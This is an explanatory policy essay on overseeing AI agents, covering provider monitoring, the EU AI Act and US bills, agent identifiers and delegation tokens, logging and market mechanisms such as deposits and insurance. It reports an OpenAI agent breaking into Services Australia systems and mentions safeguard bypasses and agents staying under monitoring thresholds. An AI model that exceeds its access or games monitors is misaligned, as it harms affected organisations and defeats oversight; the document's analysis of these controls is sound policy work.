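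The system is now called Anthropic Insights. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) describes, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each used it to investigate their own questions in about 250,000 conversations from April and May. They saw only the final categories and the share of conversations in each. When a category revealed misuse, Anthropic passed it to its Safeguards team. Google researchers have built similar tools with mathematical guarantees of privacy, including the one Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Urania*. Clio has no such guarantee, and in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private medical details from a local copy of it.

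A spammer who loses an account at one provider can open another elsewhere, so closing accounts does more good if other companies hear about it. Anthropic chooses what goes into the threat reports it publishes on misuse of its models, and in June 2026 it promised to give them to the US government before publication. In the Insights pilot, it published most of the misuse categories but changed or withheld those that described how people had got round its safeguards, fewer than 5% of the categories in each study. Holding these back is sensible, but it means outsiders learn least about the cases where the controls failed.

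### What the law reaches

The European Union has gone furthest in supervising providers. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A provider must document its model and give the businesses that build on it the information they need. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this kind of risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can demand documents, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

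The freelance programmer does not become a model provider by writing instructions and connecting a payment tool. Her assistant counts as an AI system, which falls under other parts of the Act that national authorities mostly enforce. A system's duties depend on its purpose. They will be heavy for software that ranks job applicants, while an assistant that books flights has few beyond making clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission can therefore penalise a provider that never tested how its model behaves with tools, but these powers do not give it a list of the agents running on that model or any direct authority over the people who run them.

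Illinois has also put duties on model developers through the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse the act. It also quotes Anthropic's head of state relations, who says the company looks for laws that raise the bar "for the most capable AI systems". A small firm that connects another company's model to an airline's website is not the maker of such a system. Later in July, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down or turn them off.

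According to Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that a risk rating should cover a model as it will be deployed and be revisited after updates or safeguard failures. This would close part of the gap, but if a million developers build on a model, its provider would have to rate most deployments by guesswork.

### Models that run outside any provider's sight

None of these controls work on an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer. The company that made the model has no account to close, and it cannot recall the old version after publishing a safer one.

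How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, which varies by task. When Anthropic looked into the Amazon report, it gave other models the same work. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, showed no lag: it found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic had an interest in reporting this, because it was arguing that Fable 5 had provided nothing special. Its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 also managed the demonstration. For harder work, the company claims a clear lead, saying that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model.

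Supporters of provider-side oversight can reply that a lead of even a few months is valuable. If the most dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, providers can restrict those abilities while banks and hospitals repair their software. That is a good reason to supervise providers of the most capable models, but such supervision does much less to prevent everyday misconduct by agents, since less capable models can also send fraudulent invoices.

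They can also point out that many people who use open-weight models rent them from a hosting company, because the larger ones need expensive hardware. A host could screen traffic much as Anthropic does, using existing tools such as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a freely downloadable classifier that labels a request safe or unsafe and names the policy area it most likely breaches. The host can then block the request or send it for review. Hosts would have to install the classifier by choice or be required to by law, and people who run models at home could still leave it out.

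Governments could go further and restrict open-weight models themselves. Lau and colleagues report that more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, have signed a letter against this. The signatories say restrictions would concentrate power in a few developers and hurt small businesses that depend on cheap Chinese models. Nvidia adds that defenders need open models, and cites Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, whose security team used an open model to contain an intrusion in July. Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company opposes a blanket ban but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A test before release might keep a dangerous model off the internet, but it would not let anyone see how people use the models that pass.

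Even with closed models, a person who splits a task among several providers leaves each with a fragment that may look harmless.

### Acts that are lawful only in context

Some of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its customers' software retrieved patients' medical records. A nurse might send the model the same request, word for word, to look up her own patient, which is routine, or her ex-husband, which is a breach of confidence. The hospital knows who is on duty and which patients are hers, but the model provider does not.

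Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell whether the financial trades that its model orders ever take place, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security tests. An agent that seems unsupervised may have a person checking its work at a later stage that the company can't observe.

The company sees much more in its own products. It can follow a Claude Code session from the first instruction to the last edit, and Anthropic has studied about 400,000 such sessions from some 235,000 people. A provider can also ask customers for the missing context. A security firm that has proved its identity, for example, may get help with attack code that a stranger would be refused. This works when the risk depends on who the customer is, but it does not help in the nurse's case, because the hospital is a respectable customer and only one of its thousands of lookups is wrong.

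The objection seems right for most ordinary misconduct. Providers are well placed to catch harms that are visible in the content itself, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. But when the harm depends on a customer's wishes or an employee's duties, the deployer has better evidence. A provider that tried to judge these cases would either miss most of the harm or block much legitimate work.

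### Whether providers will act against their own customers

Providers earn money from the traffic they are supposed to police. Screening adds to their costs, and each wrongful refusal annoys a paying customer. Cunningham and colleagues say that the cost and refusal rate of the first classifiers made them less practical to deploy, which suggests that commercial considerations affect how much providers do for safety.

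There is also evidence on the other side. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, knowing this would frustrate users. OpenAI pays for its monitoring of Astra. But these were prominent models, government officials were watching, and the harms in question could have ruined either company's reputation. We can't infer from either case what a provider would do about a large and profitable customer whose agents mislead travellers over refunds. The travellers don't pay the provider, and most will never learn which model the agent used.

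Biometric Update points out that each provider now decides for itself who counts as a trusted user and when to suspend someone. A regulator could set common rules and inspect a sample of the decisions, including decisions to leave an account open. This is feasible because there are only a handful of providers, which is the original attraction of the view. The Insights pilot gives outsiders some access, but not enough for an audit. Anthropic chose the three partners, and because nobody outside could read the conversations, a badly worded question could produce misleading categories that were hard to spot.

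### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The Amazon report also led the US government to order Anthropic, on 12 June, to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

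The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so businesses that could switch to them could keep their agents running.

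The episode shows that a government can stop AI agents by acting through the company that supplies their models. One letter to one company stopped every agent service that relied on these models, worldwide and within hours. No regulator could have done that by writing to developers. The letter also stopped many people whom the government did not want to stop.

The order itself was part of the trouble. An instruction to close certain accounts, or to block the technique in the Amazon report, would not have required knowing anyone's nationality, and Anthropic eventually blocked the technique for all users without keeping the models switched off. The government also had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass must be to justify a shutdown. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how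 many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The technique in the Amazon report would have scored low on added ability, going by Anthropic's own tests.

Better identity checks at sign-up would have helped with people who use Claude directly, but less with agent services. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that such an order can extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that pass requests to a restricted model, and to foreign employees who use the model through them. Suppose the travel agency had built its assistant on Fable 5. Anthropic could have confirmed that the agency was American and had an American owner without learning anything about the customer who wanted to fly to Lisbon. Only the agency could have asked the customer for a passport, and Anthropic would have needed some way to trust what the agency reported.

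## The view that agents need identities, registration and records

A signed credential is one way to make such a report believable. If an organisation that checks passports had issued one to the customer, the agency's assistant could have attached it to her request, and Anthropic could have confirmed her nationality without learning her name. Some researchers would give agents credentials too. They argue that every other kind of oversight depends on being able to tell agents apart. A court needs a defendant, a certifier needs to know that the agent on the market is the one it tested, and a bank needs to know which agent to block.

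*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares agent safety to road safety. Driver training improves how each person drives, but roads also need traffic lights, speed cameras and number plates. Most safety research resembles driver training because it tries to change the agent itself. The paper argues for more infrastructure around the agent, which helps everyone who deals with the agent, whoever built it. Linking an agent to a legal person does not require publishing that person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when a court asks, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

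### What an identifier names

Suppose a hotel's website receives a string of bad orders from the travel agency's assistant. Knowing which model sent them barely narrows down the source, because thousands of unrelated businesses may use the same one. The configuration identifies the agency, which helps if the programmer's instructions are faulty and every booking is at risk. The running instance identifies one customer's session, which matters if a hidden instruction on a web page hijacked only that session.

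Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose an identifier in two parts:

system_identifier:instance_identifier

All instances of a system share the first part of the identifier, which changes if someone replaces or retrains the model. The second part is unique to an instance, roughly a single chat session. The proposal treats the developer's instructions as extra information that an identifier can carry, along with test results, past incidents and links to any agents that this one created or that created it. A configuration probably also needs its own version number, because otherwise the assistant could keep the same system identifier after the programmer added a payment tool.

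Anyone can make up an identifier, so the recipient needs a way to check it. The issuer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the identifier's contents, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. If someone alters a single character, the check fails. An attacker could still copy a genuine identifier and attach it to another agent, so the system also has to tie the identifier to each message the agent sends.

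A valid signature shows who issued the information, but the information may still be wrong. Chan and colleagues noted in *IDs for AI Systems* that OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the document that described its risks and limits.

### How a customer's authority reaches an agent

Many agents log in as their users, so a website's records look the same whether the customer or her agent placed an order. The OpenID Foundation maintains login standards, and its white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) recommends credentials that name the user and the agent separately.

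The usual starting point is OAuth 2.0, a standard that can let a calendar app read a traveller's flights from an airline's website. The traveller logs in to the airline and approves the request. The airline then gives the app a token, a piece of data that grants limited access, so the app never learns the traveller's password. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes a person is present to give consent and that authority passes only once, from the user to one app. But an agent may work for hours while its user is away, and may delegate tasks to other agents.

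*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the standard to use three tokens. An identity provider, such as Google, issues the ordinary ID token that identifies the user. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The user then signs a delegation token that states what the agent may do and when the permission expires. The delegation token can include a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each of the other two, so nobody can reuse the user's permission for a different agent.

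Ordinary software can enforce a limit such as "hotels in Lisbon, in May, up to 250 euros", but it can't enforce "cheap but flexible". South and colleagues suggest having a language model turn the user's words into exact rules for the user to approve. They acknowledge that the model may get the rules wrong and the user may not notice, so they rely mainly on limiting which accounts, files and websites an agent can reach. A computer can enforce these limits without interpreting the user's wishes.

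### When one agent hires another

Suppose the customer also wants a hotel. She authorises the assistant to spend 600 euros on a trip to Lisbon in May. The assistant buys the flight and hires a hotel-booking agent run by another company, giving it permission, valid for one hour, to book a room in Lisbon in May for up to 250 euros. The hotel agent then books a room for March.

The permissions should only ever get narrower. If P₀ is everything the customer allowed, P₁ what the assistant passed on and P₂ what the hotel agent passes to any helper, then

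P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed addition to a widely used login standard, would require systems to check the whole delegation chain and ensure that no agent passes on more authority than it has.

With all the proposed records in place, an investigator could look for the mistake here:

| Record | Who signs or keeps it | What it shows | What remains uncertain |
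|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's ID token | Identity provider | Someone logged in to her account | Whether it was her |
| Agent-ID tokens | Identity providers | Which two agents took part | Whether either works properly |
| Customer's delegation token | Customer | She allowed 600 euros for Lisbon in May | What she asked for in the chat |
| Assistant's delegation token | Assistant | It passed on 250 euros for a room in May | What else it told the hotel agent |
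| Hotel agent's receipt | Hotel agent | How it understood its limits | Whether it followed them |
| Order log | Hotel | A March order arrived with these credentials | Why the agent chose March |

In this case, both delegation tokens specify May and the order specifies March, so the hotel agent made the error. If the assistant's token had specified March, the assistant would have been at fault. If the customer's token had specified March, she would have approved the wrong month, perhaps without reading it. The hotel could have prevented the mistake by checking the order against the permission before accepting it.

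The receipt comes from an example in the paper by South and colleagues. A project-management agent called Alice asks an accounting agent called Bob for financial data and describes the user's limits in plain English. Bob restates those limits precisely as read-only access to the vendor names and total amounts of the 2025 transactions. Alice or the user can then correct any misunderstanding before it causes harm.

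Companies can already do much of this within their own systems, where one identity provider serves everyone. It is much harder between companies. According to *AI Identity*, no standard ready for everyday use lets every website along a chain trace the authority back to the person it came from.

There are two main ways to narrow a permission. The assistant can ask a central server for a weaker token each time, which slows things down but keeps control in one place. Or it can narrow the token itself, using a format such as a macaroon. Suppose the hotel's website issued the original token. It starts with a secret key K and computes

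s₀ = HMAC(K, original permission)

HMAC is a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. To add a limit, the assistant computes

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "May only")

and passes on s₁ together with the list of limits, but keeps s₀ to itself. The hotel's website knows K, so it can repeat the calculation and check that the list is complete. The hotel agent can add further limits in the same way, but it cannot remove "May only", because that would require s₀.

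### Taking authority back

Suppose the customer cancels her trip and withdraws the assistant's permission while the hotel agent is still searching. The hotel agent already has a valid token, so the hotel's website will accept the booking if it checks only the calculation and the expiry time. South calls revocation a largely unsolved problem, especially when agents narrow and pass on tokens without contacting a central server.

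One remedy is to broadcast the cancellation. The OpenID Foundation has a protocol for this, the Shared Signals Framework, but it helps only if the hotel's website subscribes to the messages and acts on them. Another is to keep the real credentials in a vault and give agents only references to them. Cancelling a reference cuts the agent off, provided every request must pass through the vault.

When nobody can guarantee that a token will be cancelled quickly, restrictions built into it can limit the damage. South suggests capping the number of operations a token allows as well as how long it lasts. An agent that places one order a second could place 3,600 before a one-hour token expires, but only one if the token allows a single order. An organisation that discovers a compromised agent should also delete the agent's registration, since the agent may otherwise be able to get new credentials.

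Revocation can reach sub-agents only if someone knows they exist. Linking a parent agent's identifier to those of its sub-agents would provide a list of them, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that users can evade such links. For example, a user could copy the text of one session into a new one by hand.

### What a log has to record

An activity log needs enough detail to reconstruct an action and connect it to the right agent. For the hotel booking, that would probably mean the time, the user, the agent instance and its configuration, the permission it relied on, the order it sent, the reply it received, and any helper it started. South describes a common token format with a "sub" field for the user and an "act" field for the agent acting on her behalf. A website that stores both fields can later distinguish the user's own orders from her agent's.

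The visibility paper by Chan and colleagues recommends that both the deployer and the outside service keep logs. It also suggests recording changes to an agent's memory, because something the agent stored last week may explain what it does today.

Some harms take years to appear, so investigators may need old records to detect them. An agent that screens job applicants might favour one group so slightly that nobody notices until they compare thousands of decisions. But storing records for years costs money and exposes private information, and many business customers don't want their records kept that long. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that some model providers offered not to keep customers' logs, though Google's version still kept them for 72 hours.

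It also matters who holds the records. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into systems behind a statistics portal at Services Australia, a government agency, which didn't know until OpenAI told it in September. In *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, McMullen argues that governments should keep their own records, with a signature at each step. McMullen runs a company that sells control systems for agents, but the Australian case supports the point. A signature shows that nobody changed an entry afterwards, though not that the operator recorded everything. OpenAI, a large company, kept records and reported the break-in, but a stranger running an agent on a laptop might do neither.

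### From a provider's servers to a laptop

Identifiers are easiest to introduce when a large company runs the agents. The company can register each agent automatically and attach an identifier to everything the agent sends, and users may never notice. South and colleagues suggest that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could act as identity providers for agents on their own services.

The travel agency's assistant needs more cooperation, because its programmer would have to link the model provider's record of the agency's account with the agency's record of the customer.

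When someone runs OpenClaw with an open-weight model at home, nobody issues the agent an identifier unless its owner asks for one, and the only log may be a file that the owner can delete. South and colleagues point out that people who host their own agents can still use delegation tokens, but their examples are organisations that want to control their own staff and software, a reason that someone planning a fraud doesn't have.

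Honest owners need an easy way to take part. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites. Similar software could issue identifiers to agents that people run at home.

Easy registration does not guarantee that anyone is accountable. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, adopted a method that lets any program register with a server and receive credentials. According to South, this method creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a real developer or organisation.

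### Who is building it

In the United States, the work is still at the consultation stage. In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a laboratory demonstration with commercially available products, which would lead to a practical guide for businesses, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* still describes the demonstration as planned. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis (NIST, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). A guide for businesses could help the travel agency, but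 it would do little about home users who don't want to be identified.

In July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, launched a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. Biometric Update reports that 54 governments back it. The focus group's specifications go to the ITU group that writes security standards. That group's list of projects on agents grew from 8 to 25 in a year. These standards can specify how to authenticate an agent and what evidence it must leave, but governments would still have to make them compulsory and punish anyone who ignored them.

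The United Arab Emirates has gone further with its own agents. It wants AI to handle half of federal services and operations within two years, and every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning so that people and AI systems can audit them continuously. This is feasible because the government decides which agents its departments may use, but it doesn't have that control over a private developer abroad whose agent contacts a UAE business.

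Technology companies are building their own systems in the meantime. Microsoft and Okta sell identity management for agents, and Google has a payment protocol that records a customer's signed instructions and her approval of each purchase. South warned in 2025 that these products might not work together and that an agent could need dozens of identities.

The standards also have trade-offs. Under OpenID Connect, the login standard that South and colleagues extend, the identity provider can see which services an agent visits. Verifiable credentials, a rival format, let the agent prove a single fact without going through a central provider, but companies have less experience with them. A small hotel would probably support whichever system its booking software already included.

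### What registration does to a dishonest owner

A registration rule mostly binds people who intend to obey it. The travel agency would register because it has a name, an address and customers to lose. A fraudster could skip registration, give false details or use someone else's identifier. Using someone else's identifier could get an innocent person blamed, so Chan and colleagues say investigators should not treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

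Identities that are easy to create, like those on Moltbook, also weaken bans. Chan and colleagues give the example of a person who used AI to generate music, created many fake accounts to stream it and defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars.

Blocking an identity deters a fraudster only if a replacement costs more than he expects to gain before the next block. If a new identity is free and earns him 20 euros, blocking 10,000 of them gives him no reason to stop. If each identity must be linked to a verified person, he needs stolen documents or accomplices to get another, which cost money and leave evidence. The link to a person is therefore a much more useful deterrent than the agent's own number, but it also raises a dispute over privacy.

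Even an honestly obtained credential is little evidence of how an agent will behave. The hotel agent could have had a valid identifier, a valid permission and a perfect log, and still have booked March. Offering a seal of approval may even attract untrustworthy applicants. Chan and colleagues cite 2009 research that found websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than those without one.

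### When services can refuse unidentified agents

Supporters of identifiers reply that a fraudster's agent still has to deal with banks, shops and telephone companies, which can turn it away. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that creates several sub-agents to make scam calls. The telephone company refuses to connect any agent without an identifier and records the identifier with each call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the same person by tracing internet addresses, so in this case the identifiers might only save time.

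Refusal also requires the service to recognise an agent. This is fairly easy when an agent uses a connection built for software, but an agent that operates a web browser can look like a person. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, lets the company that runs an agent sign the agent's requests to websites. This helps well-behaved agents get past systems that block bots, but it does not expose an agent that pretends to be human, and tests designed to catch such agents are unreliable. Refusal therefore works best where a service already verifies everyone's identity, as a bank does when someone opens an account, because an agent posing as a person there has to pose as a particular customer.

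The rule also works only if enough services apply it. If one telephone company accepts anonymous agents, scammers will use that company, and it may welcome the business. A hotel that refuses anonymous agents loses bookings to one that accepts them. Governments could remove this incentive by requiring identifiers for certain services, such as large payments, but not for most websites.

A broad rule could shut out honest people who run their own agents. The visibility paper warns that they might have to switch to an approved company whose agents don't suit their needs or whose logging is invasive. Free identifiers would help them, but if the identifiers are also anonymous, a fraudster could collect thousands. One compromise would be to let people register any number of agents for free after proving their identity once.

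In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended only limited trials of identifiers, focused on agents that make financial transactions or contact people. They suggested that services slow down unidentified agents but still give them access. An airline could adapt this by letting any agent search for fares and asking for an identifier only when it tries to buy a ticket.

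## The view that agent markets and private certifiers can do the overseeing

Some researchers would rely on conditions of market entry for much of the oversight of AI agents. An airline, for example, could require an identifier from an agent before selling it a ticket. Agents would also have to pass tests, put down a deposit and carry insurance before they could trade, and those with bad records would lose customers. Careless and dishonest developers would lose money, so the authorities would have less need to monitor large numbers of developers directly.

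Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this case in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They argue that coordinating all agents centrally may not be feasible. The agents belong to many people and organisations, so no single party can see what the whole system is doing, and the agents act too fast for people to approve each step. A central planner would also have to weigh the wishes of millions of users. Prices can settle many conflicts locally. If two travellers' agents want the same hotel room, the traveller who cares less about being near the beach can give it up for a payment, and no central office has to compare their tastes.

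The proposal still relies on central oversight. It includes a tamper-proof record of every agent's actions and three layers of review. AI monitors enforce simple rules and flag suspicious activity, a second automated system can freeze a payment while it gathers evidence, and people judge the hardest cases. The market's operator therefore watches everyone in it, though the rules are supposed to leave much less misconduct to catch.

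### Conditions of entry

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules in more detail. Before an agent could trade, its owner would have to prove their legal identity. The agent would also need a certificate showing that it resists attacks, and authorised overseers would need a reliable way to stop it. The paper is about a future network of agents whose combined abilities might amount to general intelligence, but most of these rules could apply to today's booking assistants.

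A certificate can soon go out of date if the developer keeps changing the agent. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes certificates that lose value over time. An agent gets separate scores for obeying constraints, resisting false information and behaving well under pressure. The lowest score determines how much money the agent may handle, so it cannot make up for one weakness with a strength elsewhere. Each score then shrinks:

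score after t months = certified score × e^(−λt)

If λ is 0.05, an agent certified at 0.8 falls below a threshold of 0.6 in just under six months and has to take the tests again. Random spot checks may catch an agent that gets worse before then. Because the decay is exponential, this agent would lose 0.039 in the first month and 0.030 in the sixth, which contradicts Baxi's description of decay that starts slowly and then accelerates.

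A different formula would fix that. The tests are a bigger problem. Baxi developed them by comparing seven to nine leading models, so they reveal little about the instructions and tools that distinguish one agent service from another.

### When a deposit deters, and whom it shuts out

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent place a deposit with a third party before taking on high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to the victim or to an insurance pool.

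Suppose a dishonest owner can make 500 euros from a booking agent before anyone blocks it, and keeps that money even if he is caught. Call the gain G, the deposit D and the chance of catching him p. On average he loses p × D by cheating, so cheating stops paying when

D > G / p

Honest developers also have to find the money for the deposit. Suppose the freelance programmer now runs her own booking assistant, earns 3,000 euros a year from it and borrows the deposit at 10% interest a year.

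| Chance of catching a cheat | Deposit needed (euros) | Her yearly borrowing cost (euros) | Share of her profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 100 | 3% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 500 | 17% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 1% | 50,000 | 5,000 | 167% |

If the market catches half of all cheats, a deposit large enough to deter them costs the developer very little. If it catches fewer than about 1.7%, such a deposit costs her more than she earns. Deposits therefore make good detection more effective but are a poor substitute for it, and they burden small developers most in the markets where detection is weakest.

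The market could require a smaller deposit from a new agent by limiting what it can do. If the agent could steal at most 50 euros before a check, a 5% chance of detection would call for a deposit of 1,000 euros instead of 10,000. The limit could rise as the agent built up a record. A large company needs to deposit more. If it runs 10,000 agents that could each steal 500 euros, it could gain five million euros, and a single deposit of 10,000 would do little to deter it.

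The market also has to hold deposits long enough for complaints to arrive, or a fraudster can withdraw the money and leave. An overseer could also seize deposits by mistake. If it acted on every flag in the earlier monitoring example, it would take about a thousand deposits from honest owners for each one it took from a guilty owner. To avoid this, someone would have to review the cases first, which would require much of the labour that the deposits were meant to save.

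### Reputation that fake accounts cannot inflate

A good reputation can work like a deposit that an agent builds up by completing transactions and risks losing if it cheats. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a marketplace that gives an agent a signed credential for each transaction it completes. Later customers can ask to see these credentials and decide whether they trust the marketplace that issued them. An assistant with 400 successful bookings could lose future business by cheating, but this won't deter an owner who plans to shut it down next week.

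A fraudster could try to fake the 400 bookings by opening hundreds of accounts that buy from one another. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof of personhood, which shows that each account belongs to a different human being. BrightID does this through a network of people who vouch for each other, and Worldcoin does it by scanning irises. Either might stop one person from posing as hundreds, but hundreds of real people could still rent out their accounts. Whoever runs the market could also look for money that moves in circles among supposedly independent agents.

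Reputation is least useful for judging newcomers, and most agents may be newcomers. In the ERC-8004 registry, where under 1% of registrations looked like genuine, active agents, a customer would usually find no history. Honest newcomers can't build a record if customers avoid everyone without one.

### Charges and automatic slowdowns

Some agents do harm that no customer notices or pays for. An agent might fill a shared database with near-copies of existing entries, which makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues propose charging a fee that rises with a new entry's similarity to existing ones, so an agent would pay much more to add an entry that was 95% redundant than one that was new. They admit that whether a near-copy is harmful depends on context, since a backup is sometimes valuable.

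Another option is a tiny tax on each message between agents. At a tenth of a cent per message, a traveller's agent that compared 200 fares would pay 20 cents, and an agent that bombarded airlines with a million requests would pay 1,000 euros. The market can collect this tax without deciding whether anyone meant harm, but the tax only works for harms the market can measure. Messages are easy to count, but there is no obvious way to measure how much an agent misleads customers about refunds.

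Automatic slowdowns, or circuit breakers, deal with problems that spread too fast for anyone to investigate first. A sudden rise in transactions might trigger a limit on a few very active agents, and a more serious alarm could pause all non-essential activity until someone finds the cause. Agents could learn to stay just under a known limit, so the paper recommends keeping some triggers secret, although honest developers would then not know what to avoid either.

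### Insurance tied to audits

Insurance could give developers a financial reason to accept inspections. Suppose an unaudited booking assistant has a 2% chance each year of causing a loss of 50,000 euros, and passing an audit indicates that the chance is only 0.5%. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the annual premium would fall from 1,000 euros to 250. The owner would pay 400 euros for an audit to save 750, but would not pay 2,000. A company with a hundred times as much at risk would save 75,000 euros, so it would pay for the 2,000-euro audit.

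Premiums alone will get large operators audited sooner than small ones, unless audits become very cheap or the law requires insurance. Tomašev and colleagues want insurers not only to price risk but also to refuse to insure agents that lack adequate controls. A refusal would keep an agent out of any market that admitted only insured agents. Insurers would also need enough claims to tell a 2% risk from a 0.5% one, and a service that exists for three months produces very few.

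A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has begun to link certification to insurance. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, covers areas including security, reliability and data protection. An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to test carefully, but that reason is weaker if one firm earns fees from certificates while another pays the claims.

### Licensed private regulators

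In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose giving private firms a larger role, under public control. A government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators that could show they achieved them. Companies would have to buy services from one of these regulators. A private regulator for banks, for example, might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems.

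The proposal is meant to solve two problems. Governments are slow to turn broad aims into technical tests, and industry groups that write the tests end up making political choices, such as how much risk to accept for greater efficiency. Under the plan, elected governments would make those choices, and private regulators would compete to find the best methods. The regulators could work in many countries, with a licence from each. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which might have to buy such services, but the plan would give his company less say than letting industry set its own standards. He and Hadfield accept that the plan won't suit every case.

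The main attraction of private regulators for agents is that the government would have far fewer parties to supervise. Checking a million services a year would take 20,000 inspectors. If 50 private regulators employed those inspectors, the government could re-inspect 300 services from each regulator's list, which would probably expose any fault that affected 1% of the services on it. Those 15,000 re-inspections a year would take 300 government inspectors. The 20,000 private inspectors would still be needed, but developers would pay for them.

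California legislators have proposed parts of this system. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405, from the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency.

### A public registry with private certifiers

US Senator Mark Warner's bill would combine a government registry with private certifiers. He released a discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 29 June. On 21 July he introduced the bill as S. 5051, the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee, so it is not law.

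The June draft covers agents that people authorise to act for them on very large online platforms, defined as those with more than 50 million monthly US customers or subscribers. These platforms would have to admit a user's chosen agent on the same terms as the user. Amazon, for instance, could not let its own assistant use its shop while shutting out others. The draft would not cover an agent that dealt only with a small hotel's website.

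In return for access, an agent would have to protect the user's data and keep it out of advertising. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm or go against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It would have to keep real-time records for the user. It could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and that agent would have the same duties. No contract could waive these duties, so terms of service could not excuse the hotel agent that booked March instead of May.

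Anyone who offers an agent would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The definition includes people who run an agent only for themselves, so an OpenClaw owner would also have to register to use a platform's official entrance. The FTC could let people register by declaring that they comply. The FTC or a recognised certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration.

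The draft does not clearly keep the agent out during those 180 days, so a service that lasted three months might shut down before anyone examined it. Senator Mark Warner's office, in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), calls the list a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", which may be too strong a description of an agent whose owner has only filled in a form.

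Certifiers would publish standards at least as strict as the legal duties and periodically check agents against them. A certificate would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so the FTC would assume the agent met its duties unless evidence showed otherwise. If a customer complained that her agent favoured hotels that paid it commission, she or the FTC would need evidence strong enough to rebut that presumption.

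The FTC could remove a provider from the register, and platforms could then refuse its agents. Each affected user would count as a separate violation, so a fault that harmed 10,000 people could lead to very large fines. The U.S. Senate draft also lets platforms charge agents that use their systems unusually heavily, in proportion to the cost and risk. This is a practical form of the charges Tomašev and colleagues propose.

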